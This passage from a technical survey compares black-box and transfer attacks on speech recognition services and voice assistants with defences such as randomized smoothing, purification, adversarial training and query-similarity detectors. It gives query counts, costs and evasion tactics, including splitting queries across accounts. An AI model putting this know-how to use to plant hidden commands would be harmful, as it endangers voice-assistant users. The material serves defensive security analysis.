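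The 100% success rate is weak evidence of the method's quality, because the search starts with a clip that already works and always keeps a working one. The 30,000 queries go toward making the perturbation quieter. Five other attacks that started the same way also reached 100%, but with ratios of only 6.2 to 8.5 dB. One of them used the same kind of evolutionary search without the groups and reached 7.1 dB, so using groups cut the amplitude of the noise by more than half.

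Even so, in a test with 37 volunteers, people heard talking in 14% of the Occam clips made for Alibaba and 37% of those made for iFlytek. After listening twice, they recognized more than half of the hidden words in 6% and 21% of cases, respectively. Zheng and colleagues used 200,000 queries to produce the clips for this test, but don't make clear whether that number is per clip.

Producing any wrong text was far easier. With 200 queries, Occam succeeded every time on all five services, at 28.7 to 40.5 dB. Producing the target phrase took up to 150 times as many queries and left much louder noise. The attacker also has to wait for each answer before sending the next query, because each new candidate starts from the best one so far. At the response time Guo and colleagues measured for Microsoft, 30,000 queries would take almost five hours.

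Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, try to learn more from each query. They describe each perturbation by its direction and loudness. For a given direction, they raise the loudness until the transcript changes, then narrow down the threshold by binary search. They train a small neural network to predict this threshold from the direction. The attacker has this network's weights and can therefore use gradient descent to search for directions in which very quiet noise should work, then test those on the real recognizer.

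The target was an open Transformer recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, treated as a black box, and any change in the transcript counted as a success. After 5,000 queries per clip, the peak of the carrier was on average 29.4 dB above the peak of the perturbation. This is Carlini and Wagner's measure with the sign reversed, so it can't be ranked against Occam's figures. SignOpt, an existing attack that estimates gradients, reached 29.3 dB with the same number of queries, but the predictor reached high success rates sooner. It needed only about 100 queries when the perturbation could peak at a tenth of full scale, which is loud.

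### Searching phonemes and linguistic features

Searching over fewer values can save queries, but only if the smaller space contains perturbations that a recognizer responds to. Biolková and Nguyen also tested a search limited to combinations of 100 random signals. It had to find 100 numbers instead of tens of thousands, yet after 5,000 queries its noise was almost 10 dB louder than that of their own method.

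Guo and colleagues found that ordinary searches often got no transcript from the service. When they mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google, it returned nothing, so the search had no feedback to guide its next change. Their attack, PhantomSound, therefore builds perturbations from pieces of speech. It adds one fragment at a time from a library of 453, each lasting 50 to 300 milliseconds, and keeps a fragment if the new transcript is closer to the target. In their example, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", then "back what" and finally "backward".

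The attack then uses estimated gradients to make the fragments quieter. SignOpt uses each estimate for one small step, whereas PhantomSound keeps moving in the same direction until the attack stops working, then computes a new estimate. PhantomSound needed 301 queries on average to produce a wrong word. Amazon's service, which always returned some text, took the fewest queries (215), and Google's, which rejected unclear audio, took the most (345).

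For a target phrase, the average number of queries ranged from 1,229 at Amazon to 1,997 at Google. The attack only had to replace one word in a short command, such as "right" with "left" in "turn right". Guo and colleagues report a 68% success rate, but the attack never turned "call mom" into "call 911" at Google or IBM. They report no signal-to-noise ratio. In a listening test with 20 people, fewer than half thought the perturbation sounded abnormal at close range, and about 10% did at two metres.

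An attacker can also reuse some of these perturbations. Guo and colleagues added four that they had made from one man's commands to recordings of 100 other people. The system misrecognized the commands for 98% of the men and 74% of the women, but it output the attacker's chosen word in over half of the men's recordings and under 40% of the women's.

ALIF needs even fewer queries because the attacker computes the gradients on his own computer, using a speech synthesizer whose weights he has. Cheng and colleagues pass the text of a command to Tacotron 2, an open synthesizer that represents each letter as a list of numbers before turning it into sound. They use the gradients to alter those numbers, and also blur the resulting spectrogram, to make the speech as different as possible from a normal reading of the command. The attacker queries the service only to check that it still transcribes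 the speech as the command.

ALIF took about 35 queries per candidate clip. With the best settings, it worked for 46 of 48 combinations of phrase and service (95.8%) across Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. However, Cheng and colleagues made ten candidates for each phrase and picked the best, which would take an attacker about 350 queries per phrase. The claimed 97.7% reduction in queries compares 35 with 1,500 for earlier attacks. At 350 queries, the reduction would be 77%. With a single query per candidate, to check the finished clip, the attack worked for about a third of the phrases.

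A version for playback through a loudspeaker took 400 queries, because it tried 20 variants in each of ten rounds and submitted each one with and without added noise. At a distance of 15 centimetres, 81% of the phrases were recognised correctly in at least one of three recordings.

ALIF's clips are distorted speech that isn't hidden in other audio. Twenty volunteers rated them 1.0 on a scale from 0 (incomprehensible) to 4, and their transcripts had a word error rate of 80%. The five native English speakers among them understood more, with a rating of 1.7 and an error rate of 55%. Cheng and colleagues expect people to mistake the sound for a bad connection. That may be good enough for corrupting subtitles, but ALIF can't hide a command in a song or an ordinary conversation.

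### Substitute models

An attacker can also train a substitute model on the service's answers and attack that model with gradient descent, instead of searching for each clip separately. The best-known example, Devil's Whisper (2020), sends spoken commands to the service, trains the substitute on the transcripts, crafts clips against it, and submits the most promising ones to the service to see which work. When the service returns confidence scores, the attack uses them to filter the training recordings.

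The substitute takes about 1,500 queries to train but handles only the commands in its training data. Results also vary between studies. Guo and colleagues quote success on all ten commands at Google, Microsoft and IBM, and on four out of ten at Amazon. When Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the attack with other commands, it worked on five out of ten at Google and eight out of ten at Microsoft, both of which return scores, and on 14 out of 30 at three services that return only text. The overall success rate was 54%, at 9.2 dB. The lack of scores may explain part of the drop, but not the result at Google.

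The table brings the main results together. The figures for Devil's Whisper are from the rebuilt version.

| Attack | Goal | Target | Queries per clip | Success | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | target phrase | five services | about 1,500 to train the substitute | 54% | 9.2 dB |
| Occam | target phrase | five services | 30,000 (Google 10,000) | 100% | 14.4 dB |
| Occam | any wrong text | five services | 200 | 100% | 28.7 to 40.5 dB |
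| Biolková and Nguyen | any wrong text | SpeechBrain | 5,000 | depends on loudness limit | 29.4 dB (peaks) |
| PhantomSound | any wrong text | four services | about 300 | no overall rate given | under half of listeners found it abnormal |
| PhantomSound | one changed word | four services | about 1,500 | 68% | same |
| ALIF | target phrase | four services | about 35 for each of ten candidates | 95.8% | distorted speech, rated 1.0 out of 4 for clarity |

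### The claimed savings

Guo and colleagues give the most detailed published account of what black-box attacks cost, in a comparison of PhantomSound with Devil's Whisper. Training the substitute model for Devil's Whisper takes 1,500 queries of 25 seconds, or 625 minutes of audio. The substitute can handle ten commands, so they count 62.5 minutes for each. Testing candidate clips for a command takes another 100 queries of six seconds, or ten minutes. Each finished clip therefore needs 72.5 minutes of audio, which costs $1.74 at the $0.024 per minute they list for Google and Amazon.

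Each PhantomSound query lasts one second, so 300 queries make five minutes of audio and cost 12 cents, a saving of 93.1%. For a target phrase, PhantomSound reports about 2,000 queries, which would be 33 minutes and a saving of 54%. But it claims a saving of 65.5%, which corresponds to 25 minutes, or 1,500 queries. The 1,500 figure matches the average over the four services, while 2,000 matches Google alone, the hardest service to attack. The claimed saving is therefore right as an average but too high for Google.

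The comparison also ignores failed attempts. If a failed attack uses as many queries as a successful one, PhantomSound's 68% success rate raises its time per working clip from 25 minutes to 37. The rebuilt Devil's Whisper had a 54% success rate, so it would need about 134 minutes per working clip, which puts the saving at 73%. Correcting only PhantomSound's time would instead lower the original saving to 49%.

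Dividing the training audio among ten commands affects the amount needed per clip even more. An attacker who needs only one command still has to use all 625 minutes. If the same audio could train a substitute for 42 or more commands, the attack would need less audio per clip than PhantomSound's targeted attack, but nobody has shown that 625 minutes would be enough for that many.

### Current prices and minimum charges

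Transcription has become cheaper at some services. OpenAI charges $0.006 per minute, a quarter of the price in Guo and colleagues' comparison, and $0.0045 per minute for gpt-transcribe. The table estimates the price of each attack from its published query count at $0.006 per minute. It assumes that clips last two seconds for ALIF, three for Biolková and Nguyen, and five for Occam, and that the attacks would need as many queries today. The last column shows the price if the service billed at least 15 seconds for every request.

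| Attack | Audio sent | At $0.006 per minute | With a 15-second minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomSound, any wrong text | 5 min | $0.03 | $0.45 |
| ALIF, ten candidates | 12 min | $0.07 | $0.53 |
| Occam, any wrong text | 17 min | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| PhantomSound, one changed word | 25 min | $0.15 | $2.25 |
| Devil's Whisper, per command | 72.5 min | $0.44 | $0.53 |
| Biolková and Nguyen | 250 min | $1.50 | $7.50 |
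| Occam, target phrase | 2,500 min | $15 | $45 |

PhantomSound's cost advantage comes from sending very short clips, so a minimum charge per clip can reverse the ranking. A three-second minimum would make its targeted attack as expensive as Devil's Whisper, and a 15-second minimum would make it more than four times as expensive.

Published estimates may already be too low. In a footnote, *ALIF* puts the cost of 300,000 queries to Google at about $1,200, or 0.4 cents each. At $0.024 per minute, 0.4 cents would buy ten seconds of audio, so either the queries were much longer than PhantomSound's or Google charged for more than one second per query. At 0.4 cents per query, PhantomSound's 1,997 queries at Google would cost about $8 instead of 80 cents, and Occam's 10,000 would cost $40.

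Without a minimum charge, most of these attacks cost no more than the white-box ones. Allowing for failures, changing one word with PhantomSound would cost about 22 cents, compared with 34 cents for Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on Whisper medium. The white-box attack rewrites a whole sentence at a signal-to-noise ratio of around 30 dB, so it achieves much more for the money. Only Occam's search for a full target phrase is expensive, at $45, and even that would not deter an attacker who expects to gain from a single false command.

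### Transfer with few or no queries

An attacker who crafts a clip on an open model does not need to query the service, but ordinary perturbations transfer poorly to other models. The muting segments from Raina and colleagues worked on only one size of Whisper, and the forecasting attack from Xie and colleagues had almost no effect on Whisper.

Zheng and colleagues raised the success rate by hiding something closer to real speech in the carrier. Their second attack, NI-Occam, uses gradients from the open recognizer Kaldi to rebuild the important parts of a spoken command inside a piece of music. Crafting the clips required no queries to the target systems. They played clips for ten commands to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and iFlytek's assistant, up to three times each and from 15 centimetres away. The attack worked in 26 of the 50 combinations of command and assistant, or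 52%. Simply mixing the command into the music worked in 20% of cases, and every listener heard someone talking.

NI-Occam's clips were noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.7 dB, but listeners could identify the command in only 6.4% of them after one hearing. The success rate on Siri and the Echo fell to 20% when the clips were played from 50 centimetres away in a noisy café.

If about half of an attacker's clips transfer, the attacker could test them with one query each and would need two queries on average to find one that works. *ALIF* found a similar transfer rate: clips that fooled Microsoft's and iFlytek's speech services also fooled the same companies' subtitling tools in 10 of 21 cases, although Cheng and colleagues had not optimized them for those tools.

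*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on transfer. Its attack alters features of the speech instead of its samples. Clips crafted on Whisper small gave word error rates of 53% on Whisper large and 40% and 42% on two CTC recognizers, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Averaged over the models, the word error rate was 26.6 percentage points higher than with the best older attack in the comparison. One explanation is that different recognizers rely on similar features of speech, even when they react differently to the same fine noise.

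Ten volunteers couldn't tell the altered clip from the original in 86% of pairs, and their word error rate was 5.5% when they typed out what they heard. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the recognizer's error rate was 78% for the altered clips and 7% for the originals.

This attack can corrupt a transcript but can't produce chosen text, so an attacker can't use it to give a voice assistant a false command. The error rate also fell from 75% on the model used to craft the attack to about 40% on models of another design, so an attacker can't be sure that any particular sentence will disappear from the transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* lists commercial services and streaming recognizers among the systems that still need testing. A service that runs Whisper is probably vulnerable, but the results are weaker evidence about a service with its own model and training data.

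### How long the results last

All the attacks on commercial services described here date from before 2025, and the companies may have changed their recognizers since. *ALIF* tests how quickly clips stop working. Cheng and colleagues collected 50 to 100 working clips for each service on 1 October 2022 and submitted them again three months later. All of them still worked on Amazon, 94% on Tencent, 92% on Microsoft and 74% on iFlytek. The rates stayed the same for another two weeks, which is consistent with clips failing when a company updates its model rather than gradually.

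The ALIF paper argues that its clips survive updates better than ordinary perturbations because the search pushes them away from the point where the transcript would change. The retest included no ordinary perturbations, so it doesn't establish this. Zheng and colleagues do report that Devil's Whisper failed on updated versions of Siri. Four years of updates are a much harder test than three months, so few clips from 2022 are likely to work now.

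The attack methods may stay useful longer than the clips they produce, because an attacker can run the same search against a new model, though he can't assume it will take the same number of queries. A recognizer trained on more varied speech may need louder perturbations and longer searches. But PhantomSound struggled most with Google's service, which in 2023 returned nothing when the audio was unclear. Whisper often outputs words even for recordings without speech, so a service built on a similar decoder might give the attacker more feedback.

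## Defences against false transcripts and what they cost each side

An output cap limits how long a transcript can get, but a short transcript can still be false. To judge a defence against false transcripts, an operator can measure how much computation it adds to serving each request, how many errors it causes on speech from honest users, and how much more computation an attacker who knows about it needs to craft an attack.

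The operator has to run most of these defences on every request, because it can't tell in advance which clips are adversarial. The attacker does extra computation only once per adversarial clip. Suppose a defence multiplies the compute needed to serve a request, c, by d, and the compute needed to craft an adversarial clip, K, by m. Over N requests and M adversarial clips, the operator's added compute is N · (d − 1) · c and the attackers' is M · (m − 1) · K.

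Legitimate requests usually far outnumber adversarial clips, so a good defence must either barely increase the operator's computation or increase the attacker's by a much larger factor. Many defences do neither, because they add a processing stage in front of the recognizer. An attacker who knows about that stage includes it in every round of gradient descent, so the attacker's computation rises by about the same factor as the operator's.

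### Random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every clip before transcribing it. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, the altered clip and the original become statistically almost the same once noise is added, so the recognizer should transcribe them similarly. Olivier and Raj tried this on Whisper base. The table gives word error rates. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1.

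| Noise level | Honest speech | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

Generating the noise takes almost no computation, so a single noisy pass takes about as much computation as a normal one. However, it makes transcription less accurate. Even the weaker noise almost triples the errors on unaltered speech, and the stronger noise does worse in every column. The weaker noise would lower the average error rate only if more than about 10% of all clips were adversarial at 35 dB. Smoothing therefore suits uses where one false transcript does far more harm than many ordinary mistakes, such as voice commands that unlock a door.

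In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, the same two researchers had already looked for ways to recover the lost accuracy. They fine-tuned DeepSpeech2, a CTC recognizer, on noisy speech for one epoch. They also transcribed 16 noisy copies of each clip and combined the transcripts with ROVER, which lines them up and picks the most common word at each position. Voting on whole sentences doesn't work, because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts.

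The table gives results on 100 sentences at a noise level of 0.02. The last column shows how loud the perturbation had to be in a targeted attack. Lower figures mean louder perturbations.

| Version | Honest speech | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at 25 dB | Signal-to-noise ratio, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Trained on noise, none added in use | 13% | 46% | 83% | 15 dB |
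| Trained on noise, one noisy pass | 19% | 35% | 64% | 8 dB |
| Trained on noise, vote over 16 passes | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |

The vote, which takes 15 extra passes, cuts the error rate on unaltered speech by five percentage points but barely changes it under attack. The targeted attack still gets most of its phrase into the transcript, but its perturbation needs about nine times the amplitude, which makes it plainly audible.

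The computing time added by the extra passes depends on how busy the server is. With Whisper large on the idealized GPU from the earlier estimates, 16 copies of one clip take only about four times as long as one, because they share the weights that the GPU reads at each step. A busy server already shares the weights among many customers' clips, so running 16 copies of each clip would require nearly 16 times the capacity. ROVER's running time also grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj considered more than 50 transcripts impractical.

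Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies give transcripts within a chosen word error rate of some sentence. More than half would still do so after any perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.02 and p at 99%, the limit is 0.047. The random noise in a five-second clip has a norm of about 5.7, so the guarantee covers only perturbations with less than about one 120th of the noise's amplitude. For typical speech, that is a signal-to-noise ratio of around 50 dB, far quieter than the attacks in the table.

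Estimating p with confidence takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes per clip. On the idealized GPU, Whisper large would need about four minutes to run 10,000 passes over one window, even in batches of 64. An operator would have to do this for every request, and the resulting guarantee would not cover most published attacks.

### Averaging over the noise

Random noise also changes the attacker's gradient with every draw. An attack that ignores this can fail even when the recognizer is still vulnerable, and researchers have often mistaken such failures for security. An adaptive attack, one designed to overcome the defence, averages the gradient over s random draws in each round. This multiplies the computation needed to craft a clip by about s, just as simulating many rooms multiplies it for clips that must work when played through a loudspeaker.

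The attack in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* averages over 16 draws. Against the 16-pass vote, averaging raised the word error rate from 29% to 34% at 35 dB and from 54% to 60% at 25 dB, so the attacker does 16 times as much computation to add about five percentage points. If the defence also includes a speech-enhancement step that has no usable gradient, the attacker calculates the gradient as if that step left the audio unchanged, which takes no extra computation.

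Averaging the gradient over 16 noise draws would make the two-minute untargeted attack on Whisper medium take 32 minutes and cost about 29 cents instead of 2. Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attacks on smoothed Whisper base did this averaging, so error rates under attack may be higher than the 35.6% and 21.4% they report.

In terms of computation alone, a single noisy pass favours the operator, who needs no more computation to serve requests, while a careful attacker needs perhaps 16 times as much. A 16-pass vote removes that advantage because it also raises a busy operator's computation about 16-fold.

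### Filters that failed

Filters take the least compute of any defence and are the clearest example of a defence that fails when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences on a system that recognizes ten spoken digits. The attacker knew each defence and could compute gradients through it. The table gives the share of digits the system recognized correctly. The attacks in the first attack column limit the perturbation's loudest sample, and those in the second limit its total energy.

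| Defence | Honest speech | 100 rounds, peak limited | 100 rounds, energy limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Five filters (smoothing, downsampling, low-pass, band-pass) | 99–100% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| AudioPure (purification) | 97% | 84% | 84% |

The filters gave no protection after 100 rounds, though they can seem effective against an attacker who doesn't know about them. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a low-pass filter cut Whisper small's word error rate under a muting attack from 99.5% to 7.5%, close to the 6.5% for filtered speech without the attack. The attacker had crafted those clips against the unfiltered model. The two experiments cover different tasks, but they suggest that a filter helps mainly when attackers don't account for it.

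MP3 compression worked slightly better in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing*. An attacker who took it into account still succeeded, but needed noise with about three and a half times the amplitude, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 to 16 dB. The compression raised the error rate on unaltered speech by only one percentage point. Such a filter can be worth this small loss of accuracy if the aim is to make attacks easier to hear.

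### Purification with generative models

AudioPure, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a little noise to a clip to cover the perturbation, then restores clean speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data step by step. AudioPure runs three denoising steps by default and doesn't require retraining the recognizer.

The best number of steps depends on how loud the attack is, which the operator doesn't know. Against a quiet ten-round attack, accuracy was 94% with one step but fell to 67% with ten, because the extra noise also erases speech. When the perturbation was allowed to be eight times as loud, accuracy was 0% with one step, 53% with three and 69% with five.

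Every extra step also takes time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced diffusion-based purification for images, found that running time grew linearly with the amount of noise to remove. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes two later variants for audio. One chooses the noise level for each clip. The other adds no noise and runs the full denoising process on the input. This gives better sound but takes longer and requires a large collection of adversarial audio for training.

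An attacker who knows about the purifier has to run its steps forwards and backwards in every round. If purification takes as much computation as recognition, it roughly doubles the computation needed both to run the system and to craft an attack. The image experiments suggest that an attacker can't save work by targeting the purifier alone, because that was less effective than attacking both the purifier and the classifier. Averaging over more random draws barely helped against AudioPure, so a sensible attacker might skip the extra draws.

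AudioPure's 84% is good evidence of protection on a task with ten possible answers, but Wu and colleagues did not test the method on transcription, which has far more possible outputs. They list the added computing time as the method's main limitation.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer crafts attacks on the model while it is being trained and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. If each training example goes through k rounds of attack, the computer runs the model forwards and backwards k times to craft the perturbation and once more to update the weights. The training cost therefore rises by a factor of about

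k + 1

With careful software, a crafting round takes only about two thirds of the arithmetic of a training update, which lowers the factor for k rounds to 1 + 2k/3, or 7.7 instead of 11 for ten rounds. For the 200 rounds of Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack, the factor is 134 with careful software and 201 without. This is why, according to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing*, adversarial training is even harder to use for speech than for classification. An early attempt on speech used a single-step attack, which only about doubles the computation but protects much less.

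Whisper's training data totals 681,000 hours of audio. By the formulas used earlier, one pass over it with Whisper large would take the idealized GPU about 630 hours, or about 6,900 hours with ten attack rounds per example. Fine-tuning a finished model on 100 hours of speech takes several thousand times less GPU time.

Adversarial training doesn't change the size of the model, so serving it takes no extra computation. The developer does the extra training once per version of the model, much as an attacker computes a perturbation once per clip, and can spread that work over millions of requests. Each attack round also takes no longer, although an attacker may need more rounds or louder noise. However, the model learns to resist only the kinds of attack it was trained on. In the digit experiment, the model was trained on perturbations with limited peaks, and its accuracy was six percentage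 points lower against perturbations with limited energy.

### Eight defences on Whisper small

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) has the most useful recent measurements. It compares four versions of adversarial training with four methods that process the input, including WaveGuard, which transforms the audio, and PVP Vote, which combines several results by voting. The table gives word error rates on English speech.

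| Defence | Honest speech | Gradient descent on samples | Strongest older variant | Muting segment | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training (four versions) | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 5.9–6.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
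| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

All the attacks were crafted on the undefended model, so none was adaptive. The low error rates in the middle columns therefore measure each defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Against such an attacker, adversarial training looks best because it nearly eliminates the muting attack, adds about one percentage point of error on unaltered speech and needs no extra computation in use.

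The last column shows the attack that alters features of the speech and then rebuilds the audio. It got past every defence without being adapted to any of them, and crafting still took the usual ten seconds per clip. This is probably because the defences were designed for small amounts of noise added to the samples. The feature attack synthesizes a new voice, with no separate layer of noise to remove.

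On Wav2Vec2, a low-pass filter even raised the word error rate for these clips, from 42.1% to 48.2%. The results on Mandarin are similar, with character error rates of about 66% against adversarially trained models. One Mandarin figure looks wrong, because AudioPure has an error rate of 27.7% on unaltered speech but only 6.0% on speech with a muting segment.

An obvious defence is to train the recognizer on feature attacks too. The paper recommends work on this but doesn't test it. Each training round would have to run the voice synthesizer as well as Whisper, so the method would take more computation than the k + 1 rule implies.

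### A second recognizer

Perturbations often fail on a recognizer they weren't made for, so an operator can transcribe each clip with two recognizers and flag it if the results differ. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes such a detector for DeepSpeech. It converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so words that sound alike count as similar, and a small classifier flags the clip if the two codes differ too much.

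They proposed it partly as a response to an earlier detector, which cut a clip in two and checked whether the halves produced the same transcript as the whole. That detector's inventors conceded that an attacker could defeat it by putting the entire command in one half.

With a slightly newer version of DeepSpeech as the second recognizer, the detector classified 99.56% of 4,800 clips correctly and falsely flagged 0.38% of those that were not attacks. With three extra recognizers, including Google's and Amazon's services, accuracy rose to 99.88% and the false alarm rate fell to 0.04%. Accuracy was below 80% with Kaldi, which made many mistakes on the clips that were not attacks, so the second recognizer has to be good at transcribing ordinary speech.

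Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one clip in 10,000 is adversarial, a rate of 0.38% gives about 38 false alarms for every real attack. That rate comes from audiobook recordings, and two recognizers would probably disagree more often about noisy phone calls. The operator has to reject the flagged clips or pay someone to check them, because the detector doesn't identify which transcript is right.

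Zeng and colleagues report that detection added 0.065 seconds, or 0.74%, to an average transcription time of 8.8 seconds. The delay is this small only because the second recognizer runs in parallel on other hardware. It still roughly doubles the computation.

A modern operator could add much less computation by pairing a slow recognizer with a fast one. At the leaderboard speeds given earlier, running Parakeet CTC 1.1B alongside Whisper Large v3 would add about 5% to the GPU time for short clips. The two have different designs and almost the same accuracy, which should make perturbations less likely to work on both. Nobody appears to have tested this pair as a detector.

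An attacker who knows about the second recognizer can optimize against both at once. Each round then requires running both models, so the computation needed to craft a clip rises by about the same factor as the computation needed to transcribe it, and by more if the attack takes extra rounds. To avoid detection, the attacker also has to get nearly the same false text from both, which is harder than fooling each separately. Zeng and colleagues crafted clips for one version of DeepSpeech and then altered them for the other, and none fooled both. But they didn't optimize against both models in the same round, an approach that worked when Raina and colleagues made a muting segment for several sizes of Whisper.

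The researchers had no clips that fooled several recognizers, so they simulated them by mixing similarity scores from ordinary and adversarial clips. A detector trained on one kind of simulated clip caught as few as 10% of the clips of another kind. Training on several kinds raised accuracy to 97.2% but raised the false alarm rate to 3.5%, and the defence still depends on at least one recognizer not being fooled.

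### Speech placed before the clip

Miao and colleagues tested a simpler defence for DeepSpeech, which puts a recording of ordinary speech before every clip. This removed the target phrase "call john smith" from the transcripts of their adversarial clips and recovered about 92% of the original text. Accuracy on non-adversarial speech fell from 98.0% to 96.1%. They tested only one prefix recording and one target phrase, so the result is preliminary.

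On Whisper, a three-second speech prefix on a short clip would only replace padding, so it would add about ten decoding steps but no encoding. For long recordings, a prefix in every 30-second window would leave 27 seconds for the customer's audio and raise the number of windows by 11%. The operator also has to remove the prefix from the transcript.

A prefix might also stop the existing muting segments for Whisper. Wong and Shen found that those segments rarely worked when they began half a second into a clip, and putting half a second of other sound in front would delay them by that much.

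Miao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the prefix. If the prefix is fixed, the attacker could put the same recording before the clip while crafting the attack, which would add almost no computation per round on Whisper. The attack might still need more rounds or louder noise, since Miao and colleagues' own method failed when it hid a phrase in the middle of a clip. If the operator picked the prefix at random from a large collection, the attacker would have to average over s prefixes, which would take about s times as much computation, while the operator's computation would stay the same. A random prefix is therefore worth testing, though it could fail as filters did.

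### Looking for similar queries

An attacker who works by trial and error sends long series of nearly identical clips, while honest customers mostly send unrelated ones. *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect an attack before it succeeds. Its system reduces each clip to a fingerprint of the strongest frequencies and when they occur. Small perturbations barely change this fingerprint. The system compares it with those of the last k queries and raises an alarm if the weighted average similarity exceeds a threshold.

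They report detecting over 90% of attacks on average across four methods. They also report that neither adding random noise to the queries nor mixing in unrelated ones evaded detection.

The comparison needs no neural network, so it adds very little computation to serving, and it doesn't change any transcripts. False alarms are the main burden on honest customers. Guo, Sun and colleagues describe a false alarm rate of up to 10% as a usual limit when choosing the threshold, which is far too high for a system that blocks accounts. A customer who resubmits a file after a network failure, or tries several edits of the same recording, would look much like an attacker.

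A short memory also leaves a gap, because other queries can push the attacker's earlier ones out of it. *Blacklight* (2020), a similar system for images, stores fingerprints as hashes and looks for matches among them. Lookup time usually stays nearly the same however many hashes are stored, so an operator can compare a query with a much longer history.

The attacker can hide the attack among unrelated queries or spread it over several accounts. If every second query is unrelated, Occam's search for a target phrase costs about $30 instead of $15. If the service blocks an account after 50 similar queries, the attacker would need about 600 accounts to send Occam's 30,000 queries. ALIF needs only about 35 queries per candidate clip, so an attacker could test its ten candidates from ten accounts without triggering the limit. An attacker who crafts the clip on an open model does not send a series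 of queries.

### A worked example

Suppose that a defence doubles the operator's bill and multiplies the attacker's by ten. Whisper Large v3 takes about 0.07 seconds of GPU time for a ten-second clip at its leaderboard speed, so the defence adds another 0.07 seconds to every request. If an untargeted attack takes two minutes to craft, as on Whisper medium, the defence adds 18 minutes per adversarial clip. The two added costs are equal when there are

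9 · 120 / 0.0685 ≈ 15,800

requests for every adversarial clip. With fewer requests per attack, the defence costs the attackers more than it costs the operator. With more, the operator pays more. The table applies the same calculation to other crafting times from earlier sections.

| Attack | Crafting time, before and after | Requests per crafted piece at which the added costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
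| Any wrong text | 2 min → 20 min | 15,800 |
| Target phrase | 25 min → 4 h 10 min | 197,000 |
| Universal muting segment | 8.4 h → 84 h | 4.0 million |

The last row looks best for the operator, but an attacker can use one muting segment on many recordings. If he uses it on 10,000 clips, the break-even point falls to about 400 requests per adversarial clip. The operator then uses more compute than the attacker unless at least one request in 400 carries the segment.

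At the A100 price used earlier, a service with a million requests a day would pay about $10 a day for the defence. An attacker would pay 18 cents per clip instead of 2, so attackers' added costs would equal the operator's at about 63 new clips a day. But this comparison is a poor measure of deterrence, because an attacker who stands to gain more than 18 cents from a false transcript will pay the higher price.

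The defence benefits the operator mainly by making attacks fail. If a false transcript does $1 of damage and the defence stops half of the attacks, it saves an average of 50 cents per attempt. That covers the computing bill if at least one in about 49,000 requests is an attack, or about 20 attacks a day at this volume.

Lost accuracy can cost far more than the added computing. Smoothing added 6.2 wrong words per hundred on Whisper base, or about 1.5 in a ten-second clip of 25 words. If each extra mistake costs the customer a hundredth of a cent, the mistakes cost about 15 times as much as the added computing in this example. On those assumptions, the defence would be worthwhile only if at least one in about 3,000 requests were an attack.

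If the attacker only wants to waste the operator's computing, a defence that doubles the work for every clip also doubles the waste from an over-long one. The attacker then needs ten times as much computing to craft the clip, but only five times as many submissions to break even. For an attack with 100 rounds, that number rises from at least 200 to at least 1,000.
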